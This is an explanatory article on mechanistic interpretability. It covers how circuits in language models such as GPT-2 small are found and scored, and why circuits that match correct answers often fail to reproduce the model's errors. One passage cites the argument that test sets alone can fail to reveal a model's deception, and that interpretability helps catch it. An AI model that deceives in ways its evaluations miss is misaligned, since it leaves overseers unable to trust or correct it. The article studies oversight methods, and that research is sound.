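# Mechanistic explanations of model errors, and what studies of correct answers leave out

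## What is a circuit, and how is it tested?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compare this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers have worked out in some detail how language models continue repeated phrases, compare years and choose between names. They mostly study tasks that the model performs well, and they often filter out the prompts it answers wrongly. An explanation of a model's correct answers may not account for its mistakes.

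A *model error* is a prompt that the full model answers incorrectly. A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the part that performs a task. One of the most studied circuits handles a small piece of English grammar in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards.

### Inside a language model

GPT-2 small receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It then computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Given the prompt "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a bone to", an English speaker would continue with "Mary". John is the subject and Mary the indirect object, so the task is called *indirect object identification*, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien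 and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and published the circuit.

The model has twelve layers between the tokens and the logits. At each token position it holds a long list of numbers, which starts out as a code for the token and its place in the text. Every component reads this list, computes something and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as an equation in which the state after any layer equals the starting code plus the outputs of all components up to that point. After the last layer, a matrix turns the sum at the final position (here the word "to") into logits. Because the components' outputs are added together, researchers can calculate how much each one raised the logit for "Mary" or "John", though a rescaling step complicates the arithmetic a little.

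An *attention head* is a component that moves information between positions. It computes a *query* at the receiving position and a *key* at that position and every earlier one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more the head *attends* to that position, meaning that it gives the position more weight and copies more of its content. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer, 144 in all, and head 9.6 is number 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting at zero. The other main component, the *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), works on one position at a time. It consists of *neurons*, units that each respond to some pattern in the residual stream and add a fixed contribution, scaled by the strength of the response.

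On the IOI prompt, the natural measure of success is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". More generally, the *margin* is the logit of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival, and it is negative when the model is wrong. Comparing only the two names over 100,000 prompts from 15 sentence templates, Wang and colleagues found an average margin of 3.56, with the correct name ahead 99.3% of the time. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, took whichever token GPT-2 small ranked highest as its answer, and the model was right on 92% of the benchmark's IOI prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on another set of prompts. So how often a model makes errors on "the same" task depends on the prompts and on which rival answers count.

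### Patching and ablation

Seeing that a head attends to "Mary" does not prove that the answer depends on that head. To find out, researchers intervene. In *activation patching* they copy a component's activation, meaning its output on a given prompt, from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which for IOI could go like this:

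1. Run the model on an altered prompt, say "Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave a bone to", and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original prompt, but overwrite one head's output with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the margin has moved from "Mary" towards "John".
4. Repeat for the other heads.

The altered prompt determines what the experiment can detect. The one above changes which name occurs twice, so the experiment detects components that track the identity or position of the indirect object. A head that only signals that some name should come next behaves the same on both prompts, so it goes undetected. If the altered prompt has three different names, no name is repeated, and the experiment detects much more of the circuit.

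Copying a component's activation from the altered prompt into the original tests whether the component is necessary for the right answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is enough to restore that answer. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring either one brings the answer back. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring the effect by the difference between two logits, partly because this also reveals components that work against the correct answer.

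*Ablation* removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. The crudest method replaces the component's output with zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual output as a constant. They instead used *mean ablation*, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts. For IOI, those prompts share the original prompt's template but contain three unrelated names. The average therefore keeps information about the sentence's grammar, but not about which names it contains or whether one is repeated.

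*Resample ablation* replaces the component's output with its output on one other prompt. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer this method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, citing an earlier argument that replacing the output with zeros or an average puts the model into states it would never reach by itself.

### The circuit for IOI

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, mainly using *path patching*, a version of activation patching that alters only what one component passes directly to another. They first looked for heads with a direct effect on the margin, then for the heads that influence those, and so on down to the early layers. They ended with 26 heads at particular token positions, about 1.1% of all the head-position pairs in the model. Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output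 the one that remains.

| Group | Heads | Where it acts in the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went", just after the first "John" | Records that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | Attends to "went" and signals the same repeat |
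| Subject-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The final "to" | Lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Positive name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | The final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | The final "to" | Mostly copy names if the positive name movers are missing |

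The model detects the repeated name by two routes. Duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. In the other route, previous-token heads first record at "went" that the preceding token was "John", and induction heads then match the second "John" to that record. Both routes add the position of the first "John" to the residual stream at the second.

The subject-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where their output enters the queries of the name movers. Wang and colleagues separated two signals in that output, the repeated name and its position, by patching in outputs from prompts in which one or both were reversed. The average margin was close to 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*, so position had more than twice the effect of the name. Each variable is 1 when its signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed, and *name* is 0 when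 the name is random. Reversing both signals changed the average margin from 3.55 to −3.16, because the name movers attended to the subject and copied "John".

The positive name movers copy almost any name. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, that name ranked among the head's top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers instead make the name they attend to less likely, which is odd in a circuit that produces the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions, because training heavily penalises confident wrong ones.

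Surprisingly, ablating all three positive name movers reduced the margin by only 5%, because backup heads that had contributed little before now raised the logit of "Mary". Wang and colleagues kept the eight strongest backup heads. Four resemble ordinary name movers. The other four vary, and one attends more to the first "John" than to "Mary". The cause may be dropout, a training technique that disables parts of the network at random, but the researchers did not test this.

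The list contains only attention heads. The MLPs stay active whenever researchers run this circuit, and they affect the result. Ablating all the MLPs after the first layer lowers the average margin to −1.1.

### Scoring a circuit

To run a circuit, researchers run the whole model with everything outside the circuit ablated (for IOI, all the other heads). *Faithfulness* is how closely the result preserves the full model's behaviour under a stated metric. Wang and colleagues compared average margins directly. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the margin. Mueller and colleagues use a normalised version, which is now common:

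F = (m_C − m_empty) / (m_M − m_empty)

Here m_M is the full model's average margin over the test prompts, m_C is the circuit's, and m_empty is that of an empty circuit, in which every component that could have belonged to a circuit is ablated. Subtracting m_empty excludes the margin that would be there without the circuit.

In an invented example with three prompts, the model's margins are 5, 3 and 1, so m_M = 3. The circuit's are 4.25, 3.5 and 0.5, so m_C = 2.75. The empty circuit's are 1, 0.2 and 0.3, so m_empty = 0.5. Then F = (2.75 − 0.5) / (3 − 0.5) = 0.9. The margins are averaged before the division, so F is a single number for the whole set of prompts, and the circuit's excess on the second prompt offsets part of its shortfall on the other two.

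An F of 0 means that the circuit's average margin equals the empty circuit's, and an F of 1 means that it equals the full model's. F can exceed 1. When Wang and colleagues removed the two negative name movers from the IOI circuit, its average margin rose to 4.07, higher than the full model's. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores across a range of circuit sizes, one that rewards a high F and one that penalises any distance from 1.

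F also depends on the method used to ablate the rest of the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, retested the 26-head circuit and obtained an F of 0.956 under mean ablation but 0.644 under resample ablation. They also counted how often the circuit and the model give the same answer, separately for prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

A circuit could omit backup heads and still do well on any such score, so Wang and colleagues added a test of *completeness*. They ablated the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The IOI circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but a targeted search found sets whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the original margin. They also tested *minimality*, which requires every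 head in the circuit to make a difference under some condition. All 26 did, though for some the effect was small.

Finding this circuit took much manual work. Conmy and colleagues describe the steps that this and similar studies follow. Researchers choose a behaviour the model displays, prompts that elicit it, and a metric. They decide how finely to divide the model, then patch until only the necessary connections remain. ACDC, a program by Conmy and colleagues, automates the patching. It starts at the output and works towards the input, cutting each connection whose removal changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. A faster but somewhat less accurate method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once.

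### Features and attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are coarse units, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Much recent work therefore looks for *features*, which are directions or units in a model's activations that represent a recognisable concept. Researchers commonly find them by training a second network to reproduce the activations with only a few of its own units active at a time.

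Researchers also often use two simpler tools, probes and steering. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. For example, a probe could be trained to identify which name occurred twice from the residual stream at the final "to". Its success would show that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. *Steering* means changing activations during a run to change the output, for example by adding a feature's direction. Unlike probing, it tests whether the activations affect the output.

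An *attribution graph* is a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic build these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first train a network of features to imitate the outputs of the model's MLPs, then calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to later ones. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general, and another runs from "Michael Jordan" to features for basketball. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so they test it by steering. Suppressing either group of features lowered the logit of "basketball" substantially but had much less effect on the other group, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

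The method takes the attention weights as given, so a graph for the IOI prompt could show that "Mary" contributed to the answer, but not why the name mover heads attended to "Mary" instead of "John", which is most of what the 26-head circuit explains.

The imitation of the MLPs is also imperfect. The part of their output that the features fail to reproduce is added to the graph as *error nodes*, which feed other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation of their own. Despite the name, they do not mark model errors. In one example, a user asks in scrambled lettering for a macro that searches for passwords, and the model correctly refuses even though almost all the nodes over the scrambled words are error nodes.

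## How do wrong answers drop out of circuit studies?

A model's mistakes can drop out of a study when researchers choose the task, select prompts, score and average the results, or decide what to publish. Most of these choices have a sensible reason, but together they can leave very few mistakes to explain.

### Choosing the task

Conmy and colleagues report that researchers most often study a clearly defined behaviour, because its circuit is easier to interpret than the mix of circuits behind a vague one. For a few very small models, researchers have worked out the algorithm behind the answers to every input in the training distribution. Conmy and colleagues considered this intractable for language models in 2023, which is why researchers study one task at a time. Their program ACDC needs a set of prompts on which the model's predictions show a noticeable pattern, so unrelated mistakes would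 not qualify.

In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where any two-digit number above 17 is a sensible answer. Zhang and colleagues left this task out of their work on errors because, by their account, Hanna and colleagues' study of it reported that the model's top answer was correct 100% of the time. The greater-than circuit may explain very well how the model compares years, but these prompts produce no wrong answers to test that explanation on.

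Mueller and colleagues write that a mechanistic analysis is meaningful only if the model can generally do the task. GPT-2 small gets 6% of their simple multiple-choice questions and 3% of their school science questions right, and their circuit results include it only for IOI. This condition is reasonable, since a model that almost always fails at a task may have no mechanism for it. But the same preference for high accuracy steers researchers away from tasks that a model gets right about half the time, which would supply many errors as well as many successes.

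### Filtering the prompts

Even on a task that suits it, a model gets some prompts wrong, and researchers can discard those prompts. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". For each of the four basic operations, they sampled 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it, using only prompts that the model completed correctly. They wanted to reduce noise and ensure that the circuit contained only components responsible for correct answers. They cite the IOI study as a precedent, although that study's average margin also includes the few prompts on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name.

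Nikankin and colleagues kept the filter for several later steps. They trained and tested their probes on correctly completed prompts, and when they ablated groups of neurons, they measured how many previously correct answers the model lost. In Llama3-8B, their main example, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. They concluded that it accounts for 96% of the model's performance, but that figure covers only correct answers. Near the end, they examined a sample of 50 wrong prompts and 50 right ones, and attributed the failures mainly to weak support for the correct answer.

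Only one of the MIB benchmark's two tracks has a stated filter for wrong answers. Mueller and colleagues describe no filter for the circuit localisation track, which compares methods for finding circuits, and errors remain in its data. Across six combinations of model and task, Zhang and colleagues counted 187 to 849 model errors on the training prompts, or 4.9% to 41.1% of the total.

The causal variable localisation track tests whether a model represents a particular concept in a particular place. For addition, the concept is the carried 1. Researchers run the model on "17+25=", but overwrite the features that they think hold the carry with their values from "30+47=", where there is nothing to carry. If they have found the right features, the answer changes from 42 to 32. For this track, Mueller and colleagues remove every example in which the model answers the original prompt or any of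 its altered versions incorrectly, so the only wrong sums in the experiment are those the researchers deliberately cause.

Requiring right answers to both prompts in a pair can remove a lot of data. Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model that Mueller and colleagues tested, gets 65% of the benchmark's additions right. If its errors on the two prompts were independent, only about 42% of the pairs (0.65 × 0.65) would remain. They mention explaining failures as a possible extension of the track.

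### Scoring and averaging

Keeping errors in the data does not guarantee that they affect the score. The circuit track's metric compares the logit of the correct answer with the logit of the answer that would be correct for the altered prompt. For "The sum of 27 and 64 is:", the correct answer is 91. The altered prompt might be "The sum of 42 and 29 is:", where the correct answer is 71. If the model answers 81, the metric still compares 91 with 71 and does not include the logit of 81. A component that only raised that logit would not affect the score, even if it caused the mistake. The margin avoids this problem because it uses the strongest rival, whatever that is.

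Restricting the possible answers can also hide errors. Llama-3.1 8B was right on 71% of Mueller and colleagues' IOI prompts when they took the top-ranked token as its answer, and on 100% when they compared only the listed answer choices. In nearly all of its mistakes, the model ranked some other token above both names, so comparing only the names misses these errors.

Mueller and colleagues score circuits in two ways, one of which favours components that help the model answer correctly. For this score, which rewards a high F, they build circuits from the components with the largest positive effects, so a component that pushes strongly towards wrong answers ranks last. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method that patches each connection separately scored 2.30, the best result for that task and model, and its circuits favoured the correct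 name far more strongly than the model does. For the other score, which penalises any distance from 1, they rank components by the absolute size of their effects. They suggest this score for explaining the model's full algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. ACDC compares the model's whole probability distribution with the circuit's, so it doesn't need a right answer.

But all of these methods average over prompts, and an average can hide an error even when the metric registers it. A component might do nothing on 99 prompts and push the model 3 logits towards a wrong answer on one. If the correct answer on that prompt would otherwise lead by 1 logit, it now trails by 2, and the model gets the prompt wrong. The component's average effect is 0.03 logits. Another component that adds 0.1 logits to every correct answer, and never changes which answer wins, has an average effect more than three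 times as large. If researchers filter out errors first, they remove the only prompt on which the first component acts, and its average effect becomes zero.

Leaving this component out of a circuit hardly changes the circuit's faithfulness. If the model's average margin is 3 and the empty circuit's is 0, a circuit that lacks only this component has an average margin of 3.03, which gives an F of 1.01. That score is almost perfect, even though the circuit gives the right answer on the only prompt the model got wrong.

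In the IOI data from which Zhang and colleagues extracted circuits, the full model answers 135 of 13,000 prompts incorrectly, or about 1%. They recommend dividing the prompts by whether the full model answers correctly before evaluating any circuit, then reporting how often the circuit and model agree in each group. Many circuits they tested this way matched the model far less often on its errors than on its correct answers.

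Competition between methods may add to the problem. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a contest, built on MIB, that ranked circuit-finding methods by their faithfulness across circuit sizes. Methods that filter out components with unstable contributions did particularly well. A component that acts on only one prompt in a hundred makes a very unstable contribution. Whether these methods discard the causes of errors depends on how each one measures stability, but a benchmark based on average faithfulness gives their designers little reason to check.

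### Choosing what to publish

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. They are unusually open about how they selected their examples. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published examples success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limitations of their tools.

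Success here means explaining the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. A graph can be unreadable for a prompt that the model answers correctly and clear for one that it gets wrong. This selection therefore removes model errors only if they are harder to explain than right answers, and the figure of a quarter is not broken down to show whether they are.

Studying selected cases limits how far the results generalise. Lindsey and colleagues say their case studies prove that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts, but that they cannot guarantee more. For example, in about half of the poems they examined, they found features for a rhyming word that the model had apparently planned. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their tools may have missed the features.

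### Should researchers study successes first?

Correctly answered prompts are the appropriate data for studying how a model gets arithmetic right, which is what Nikankin and colleagues say they wanted to isolate. A model can get a sum wrong for many different reasons, and a study that pools these errors may find only a weak trace of each reason.

Many experiments also need a definite prediction. In the carry experiment, a model that answers 42 should switch to 32 after the intervention. If it had originally answered 45, the expected result would be unclear. The answer might fall by ten to 35, or the original mistake might have come from the features the researchers are overwriting.

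Knowing how a model normally works can also help explain its errors. When Zhang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name, they started from the subject-inhibition heads and name movers in the published IOI circuit. Without that earlier work on mostly correct answers, they would have had little to relate their findings to.

Errors can also be scarce. Zhang and colleagues designed their study around errors, but they dropped MIB's addition and simple multiple-choice tasks because the public test sets yielded only seven and five model errors, respectively, too few for a reliable estimate.

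Discarding errors can make a bad rule look like a good one. Suppose a model always completes an IOI prompt with whichever name came first. It correctly answers "Mary" when the prompt is "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a bone to", but wrongly answers "Mary" when Mary is the one giving the bone. After researchers remove the errors, every remaining prompt fits both the crude rule and the correct one. A well-chosen altered prompt would expose the difference, but a filter that also requires right answers on altered prompts would remove that prompt.

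A broader objection concerns what interpretability is for. In *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, Stephen Casper, posting as scasper (2023), argued that test sets alone can fail to reveal undesirable solutions such as overfitting or deception, and often encourage them. He thinks interpretability tools are valuable mainly because they let people evaluate a model in a more open-ended way, and he complained of a significant gap between the research and its engineering applications. When the host of the podcast AXRP (2023) asked him whether interpretability was basically about finding and fixing bugs in models, Casper replied, "I think so," and added that many others have different motivations. He was especially concerned with dangerous behaviour on very anomalous inputs. An average over ordinary prompts would include few such inputs, if any.

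Some replies to Casper's post defended slower work. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that tools might not be useful yet because a sound plan is still missing some components. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, gave the example of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Nanda considers understanding it important for studying circuits in language models properly. If so, it would be too early to judge today's tools by the bugs they find.

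*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes understanding a model as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve practical goals. These inputs include ones the model gets wrong.

The arguments for filtering out wrong answers are strongest when researchers are looking for a circuit, because a clean signal matters most then. They are much weaker when researchers evaluate the circuit, because they have already found it and running it on the discarded prompts takes little extra work.

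### Four tests for an explanation of an error

Zhang and colleagues consider reproducing a model's exact wrong answers a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. The four tests below start with that one and add three of this reference's own. Suppose a model answers "17+25=" with 32, and a researcher claims that it failed to carry the one.

1. The explanation reproduces the same wrong answer. A circuit that represents the researcher's claim should output 32. If it outputs 42 it has lost the error, and if it outputs 37 it has made a different one. The test is easier to pass in the usual version of IOI, where there are only two possible answers and so only one way to be wrong.

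2. The proposed cause can induce that kind of error in a good run. If the model correctly answers "38+14=" with 52, switching off the carry should change the answer to 42. It is not enough for the answer to become wrong, because almost any large disturbance can spoil a right answer.

3. Removing the cause repairs the error without breaking right answers. Two numbers are needed here: the *fix rate*, which is the share of wrong answers that an intervention corrects, and the *break rate*, which is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 10,000 prompts. An intervention with a fix rate of 80% and a break rate of 1% corrects 80 answers and spoils 99, so the model ends up slightly worse than before.

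4. The explanation predicts new errors. Before running the model on fresh sums, the researcher should be able to list the ones it will get wrong, along with the wrong answers. If the model never carries, it should fail whenever the units add up to ten or more, and each answer should be too low by ten. If it also gets "12+25=" wrong, something else is going on as well. If it gets most sums with a carry right, the researcher still has to explain what was different about 17 and 25.

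## Do circuits that pass the usual tests reproduce the model's mistakes?

Circuits that pass the usual tests mostly do not reproduce the model's mistakes. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran two published circuits, and others found automatically, on prompts that the full model gets wrong, and checked whether each circuit gave the same wrong answer. Many circuits that matched nearly all of a model's right answers matched fewer than half of its errors.

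### Counting right and wrong answers separately

For every prompt, Zhang and colleagues fix a list of candidate answers. On IOI the candidates are the two names in the sentence. The answer, for the model and the circuit alike, is the candidate with the highest logit. They then define three quantities:

- *Correct agreement*, A_ok, is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives.
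- *Error agreement*, A_err, is the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.
- The gap, Δ, is A_ok − A_err.

Both kinds of agreement compare the circuit with the model, not with the correct answer. If the right name is "Mary" but the model answers "John", a circuit that answers "Mary" has failed to explain the model, even though its answer is correct.

A single agreement figure for all prompts would hide such failures, because errors on IOI are rare. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit by Wang and colleagues had a correct agreement of 99.5% and an error agreement of 15.2%. Its overall agreement was therefore 0.99116 × 99.5% + 0.00884 × 15.2%, or about 98.8%, even though it did not reproduce about 750 of the 884 errors. A rule that always gave the correct name would agree with the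 model slightly more often, on 99.1% of prompts, and would reproduce none of the errors.

Vision researchers encountered this problem earlier. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares people with image-recognition networks, argues that when two systems are nearly always right, their agreement is weak evidence that they work the same way, and their few errors are much more informative. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) gives the reason: two systems must agree when both are right but can give different answers when both are wrong.

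Each IOI prompt has only one wrong name, so a circuit that fails to reproduce the model's error gives the right answer. By this count, the 26-head circuit is right on about 99.4% of prompts, slightly more often than the model it is supposed to explain.

### Results on three kinds of task

Zhang and colleagues compared the 26-head circuit with three they extracted automatically with ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. EAP-IG is a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the altered prompt and the original. Edge Pruning trains a gate on every connection and closes as many gates as it can while preserving the model's output. The results below are for IOI under mean ablation.

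| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness (F) | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (three runs) | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With two candidates, tossing a coin would reproduce about half of the model's errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer, so they lean towards the correct name in a way that noise alone would not explain.

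The automated methods had no built-in reason to do so, because Zhang and colleagues set all three to match the model's whole output distribution. They measured the match by *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They also tried *optimal ablation*, which replaces each ablated component with a constant trained to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's. With optimal ablation, the hand-built circuit's correct agreement rose to about 100%, while its error agreement fell to 10.0%.

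The second task involves docstrings, which are notes in a Python program that describe a function's arguments in order. A prompt might contain a function starting "def port(self, order, match, fields, model, old, parent)" and a docstring that has already described "fields" and "model", so the next name should be "old". The model is a four-layer network with attention heads and no MLPs. Choosing among 14 candidate names, it gets 3,536 of 10,000 test prompts wrong.

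Under mean ablation, the published docstring circuit of eight heads reproduced 77.1% of the model's correct answers and 35.8% of its errors (its error agreement). The EAP-IG circuit was an exception to the general pattern, reproducing 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. With 14 candidate answers, a circuit could hardly match that many errors by chance. But the EAP-IG circuit had the lowest faithfulness of the four docstring circuits, at 0.651. Across the four, error agreement falls steadily as faithfulness rises, and the published circuit has the highest faithfulness (1.017) and the lowest error agreement. Anyone choosing among them by average faithfulness would have picked one of the two circuits with the lowest error agreement.

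A small gap between correct agreement and error agreement can also be a bad sign. When Zhang and colleagues switched the published docstring circuit from mean to resample ablation, the gap shrank from 41.3 percentage points to 8.2 because correct agreement fell to 47.2%. Error agreement barely improved, to 38.9%.

The remaining tests use six combinations of model and task from the MIB benchmark. Five involve ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions with an easier part (ARC-Easy) and a harder one (ARC-Challenge), and the sixth is subtraction with numbers of up to two digits. Gemma-2 2B on ARC-Challenge is a typical case. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections preserved 80.3% of the right answers and 54.4% of the wrong ones, a 26-point gap that doesn't show up in the benchmark's scores. Averaged across circuit sizes, the same method scored 1.00 on the benchmark's measures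 of performance and 0.05 on distance from the model, where 0 is perfect.

Error agreement is higher on ARC than on IOI, and components outside the circuits may be part of the reason. The altered ARC prompts, which follow a design by Mueller and colleagues, replace the answer letters with numbers but keep the science the same. The ablated components therefore still carry information about the question. If a model errs because it has a scientific fact wrong, those components could pass the mistake on to the circuit.

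### Are the errors just rare, or close calls?

Averaging may hide the causes of errors simply because errors are scarce, as in the IOI data. But the gap remained at most circuit sizes on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma gave wrong answers to 430 (38.4%) of the 1,119 questions used to extract circuits.

Zhang and colleagues also reran ACDC on IOI and gave the few errors half of the total weight in the average. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 100,000 prompts with 884 errors, that would mean reproducing about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer right answers. Collecting more errors worked a little better than reweighting the existing ones. With 500 errors and 500 right answers, error agreement was 44.2% and correct agreement 91.4%. The rarity of errors therefore explains part of the low error agreement on IOI, but the circuit still fails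 to reproduce most errors when they are no longer rare.

Another possibility is that the model's wrong answers win by small margins. If the logit for "John" is only 0.2 higher than the logit for "Mary", a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the answer. A circuit that differed from the model only by random noise would then reproduce most of the right answers but miss many of the errors, because most right answers win by a wide margin.

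To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that had a similar gap between the model's two highest candidate logits. The gaps within a pair could differ by at most 0.1. If noise were the whole explanation, the circuit would do equally well on the errors and the matched correct answers.

On some ARC settings, closeness explained nearly all of the gap between right answers and errors. A circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B preserved 80.0% of all right answers on ARC-Challenge but only 46.7% of the close ones, which is lower than its error agreement of 54.9%, so closeness accounts for the whole gap for that circuit. With Gemma on ARC-Easy, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at several circuit sizes after accounting for closeness. The subtraction data could not show whether closeness explained the gap, because only 20 of the 56 errors had a suitable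 match.

On IOI, matching made little difference to the results for most circuits. Of the 884 errors, 805 could be matched with an equally close right answer. The hand-built circuit preserved 94.9% of these right answers and 14.8% of the matched errors. A gap between right and wrong answers remained for all four circuits under all three kinds of ablation. Noise would have reversed right and wrong answers about equally often, so these circuits must lack something that pushes the model towards the wrong name.

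Some attempts to recover the errors raised error agreement without explaining the errors. Zhang and colleagues computed the replacement activations from prompts that the model gets wrong, and error agreement on IOI improved. But adding a constant to the logit of the subject's name on every prompt worked at least as well. The constant makes the wrong name win more often, but it doesn't explain why the model fails on a particular prompt. On ARC-Challenge with Qwen-2.5 0.5B, fixed adjustments to the answer letters raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. Part of that circuit's disagreement with the model evidently came from a bias toward certain letters, and correcting that bias doesn't show how the model processed the question.

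### What the IOI circuit leaves out

To find what the 26-head circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues kept it intact and searched for attention heads to add. Each candidate was a *node*, meaning one head at one position in the sentence, and there were 3,574 of them. The search went as follows:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much each candidate would help.
2. Add the most promising ones, alone and in groups, and run every enlarged circuit on 42,584 training prompts, which include 463 model errors.
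3. Keep the addition with the best score, and repeat.
4. On separate prompts, delete additions that turn out to be unnecessary.

The score was

J = A_err − 8 × max(0, d − 0.005) − λ × P

Here d is the fall in correct agreement compared with the original circuit, P is the average number of added nodes per prompt, and λ is a small constant that penalizes large circuits. A fall of up to half a percentage point carries no penalty, but each further point cancels out an eight-point gain in error agreement.

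The search added 63 nodes, more than tripling the circuit's size. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers. Overall agreement rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%, so a researcher tracking only that figure would have seen almost no change.

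Adding any heads might help, regardless of their function, so the researchers also built random extensions with the same structure. These reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%. Size alone accounts for some of the improvement, but typically much less than half. As another control, they added a constant to the subject's logit in the original circuit, chosen so that correct agreement fell about as much as in the extended circuit. This reproduced only 20.4% of the errors, so the new nodes do more than raise the subject's logit by a fixed amount.

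The extension also helped under resample ablation, although the search had used mean ablation. Agreement on errors rose from 40.9% to 60.9%, and agreement on correct answers rose from 91.4% to 97.7%. But on another 5,200 prompts under mean ablation, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the search was meant to allow.

Zhang and colleagues then traced how the added nodes produce the 137 newly reproduced errors. In the published account of subject inhibition, the object of the sentence ("bone" in the earlier example) plays no part. In the extended circuit, some of the added heads bring in information from the object, which changes what the subject-inhibition heads read. Their altered output enters the name movers' queries, so the name movers attend more to the subject and copy the wrong name. In one example, the answer changes from "Sara" to "Courtney",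 the person doing the giving.

To check this route, the researchers isolated the part of the subject-inhibition heads' output that comes from the second mention of the subject. They patched the extended circuit's version of it into the name movers' queries in the original circuit and left the name movers' other inputs unchanged. The original circuit then gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. Its heads can therefore make most of these mistakes, but without the patch they never receive the signal that causes them.

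To test the effect of the object itself, the researchers prepared a second version of each prompt in which the object was "snack", and gave the added heads the information they would have retrieved from that word. Everything else still came from the original prompt, including how strongly the heads attended to each position. This change alone restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts, a fix rate of 78%. When the researchers repeated the experiment but held the subject-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence therefore passes through the subject-inhibition heads, but some does not. The experiment does not show which property of the object matters. It also covers only errors, so it provides no break rate.

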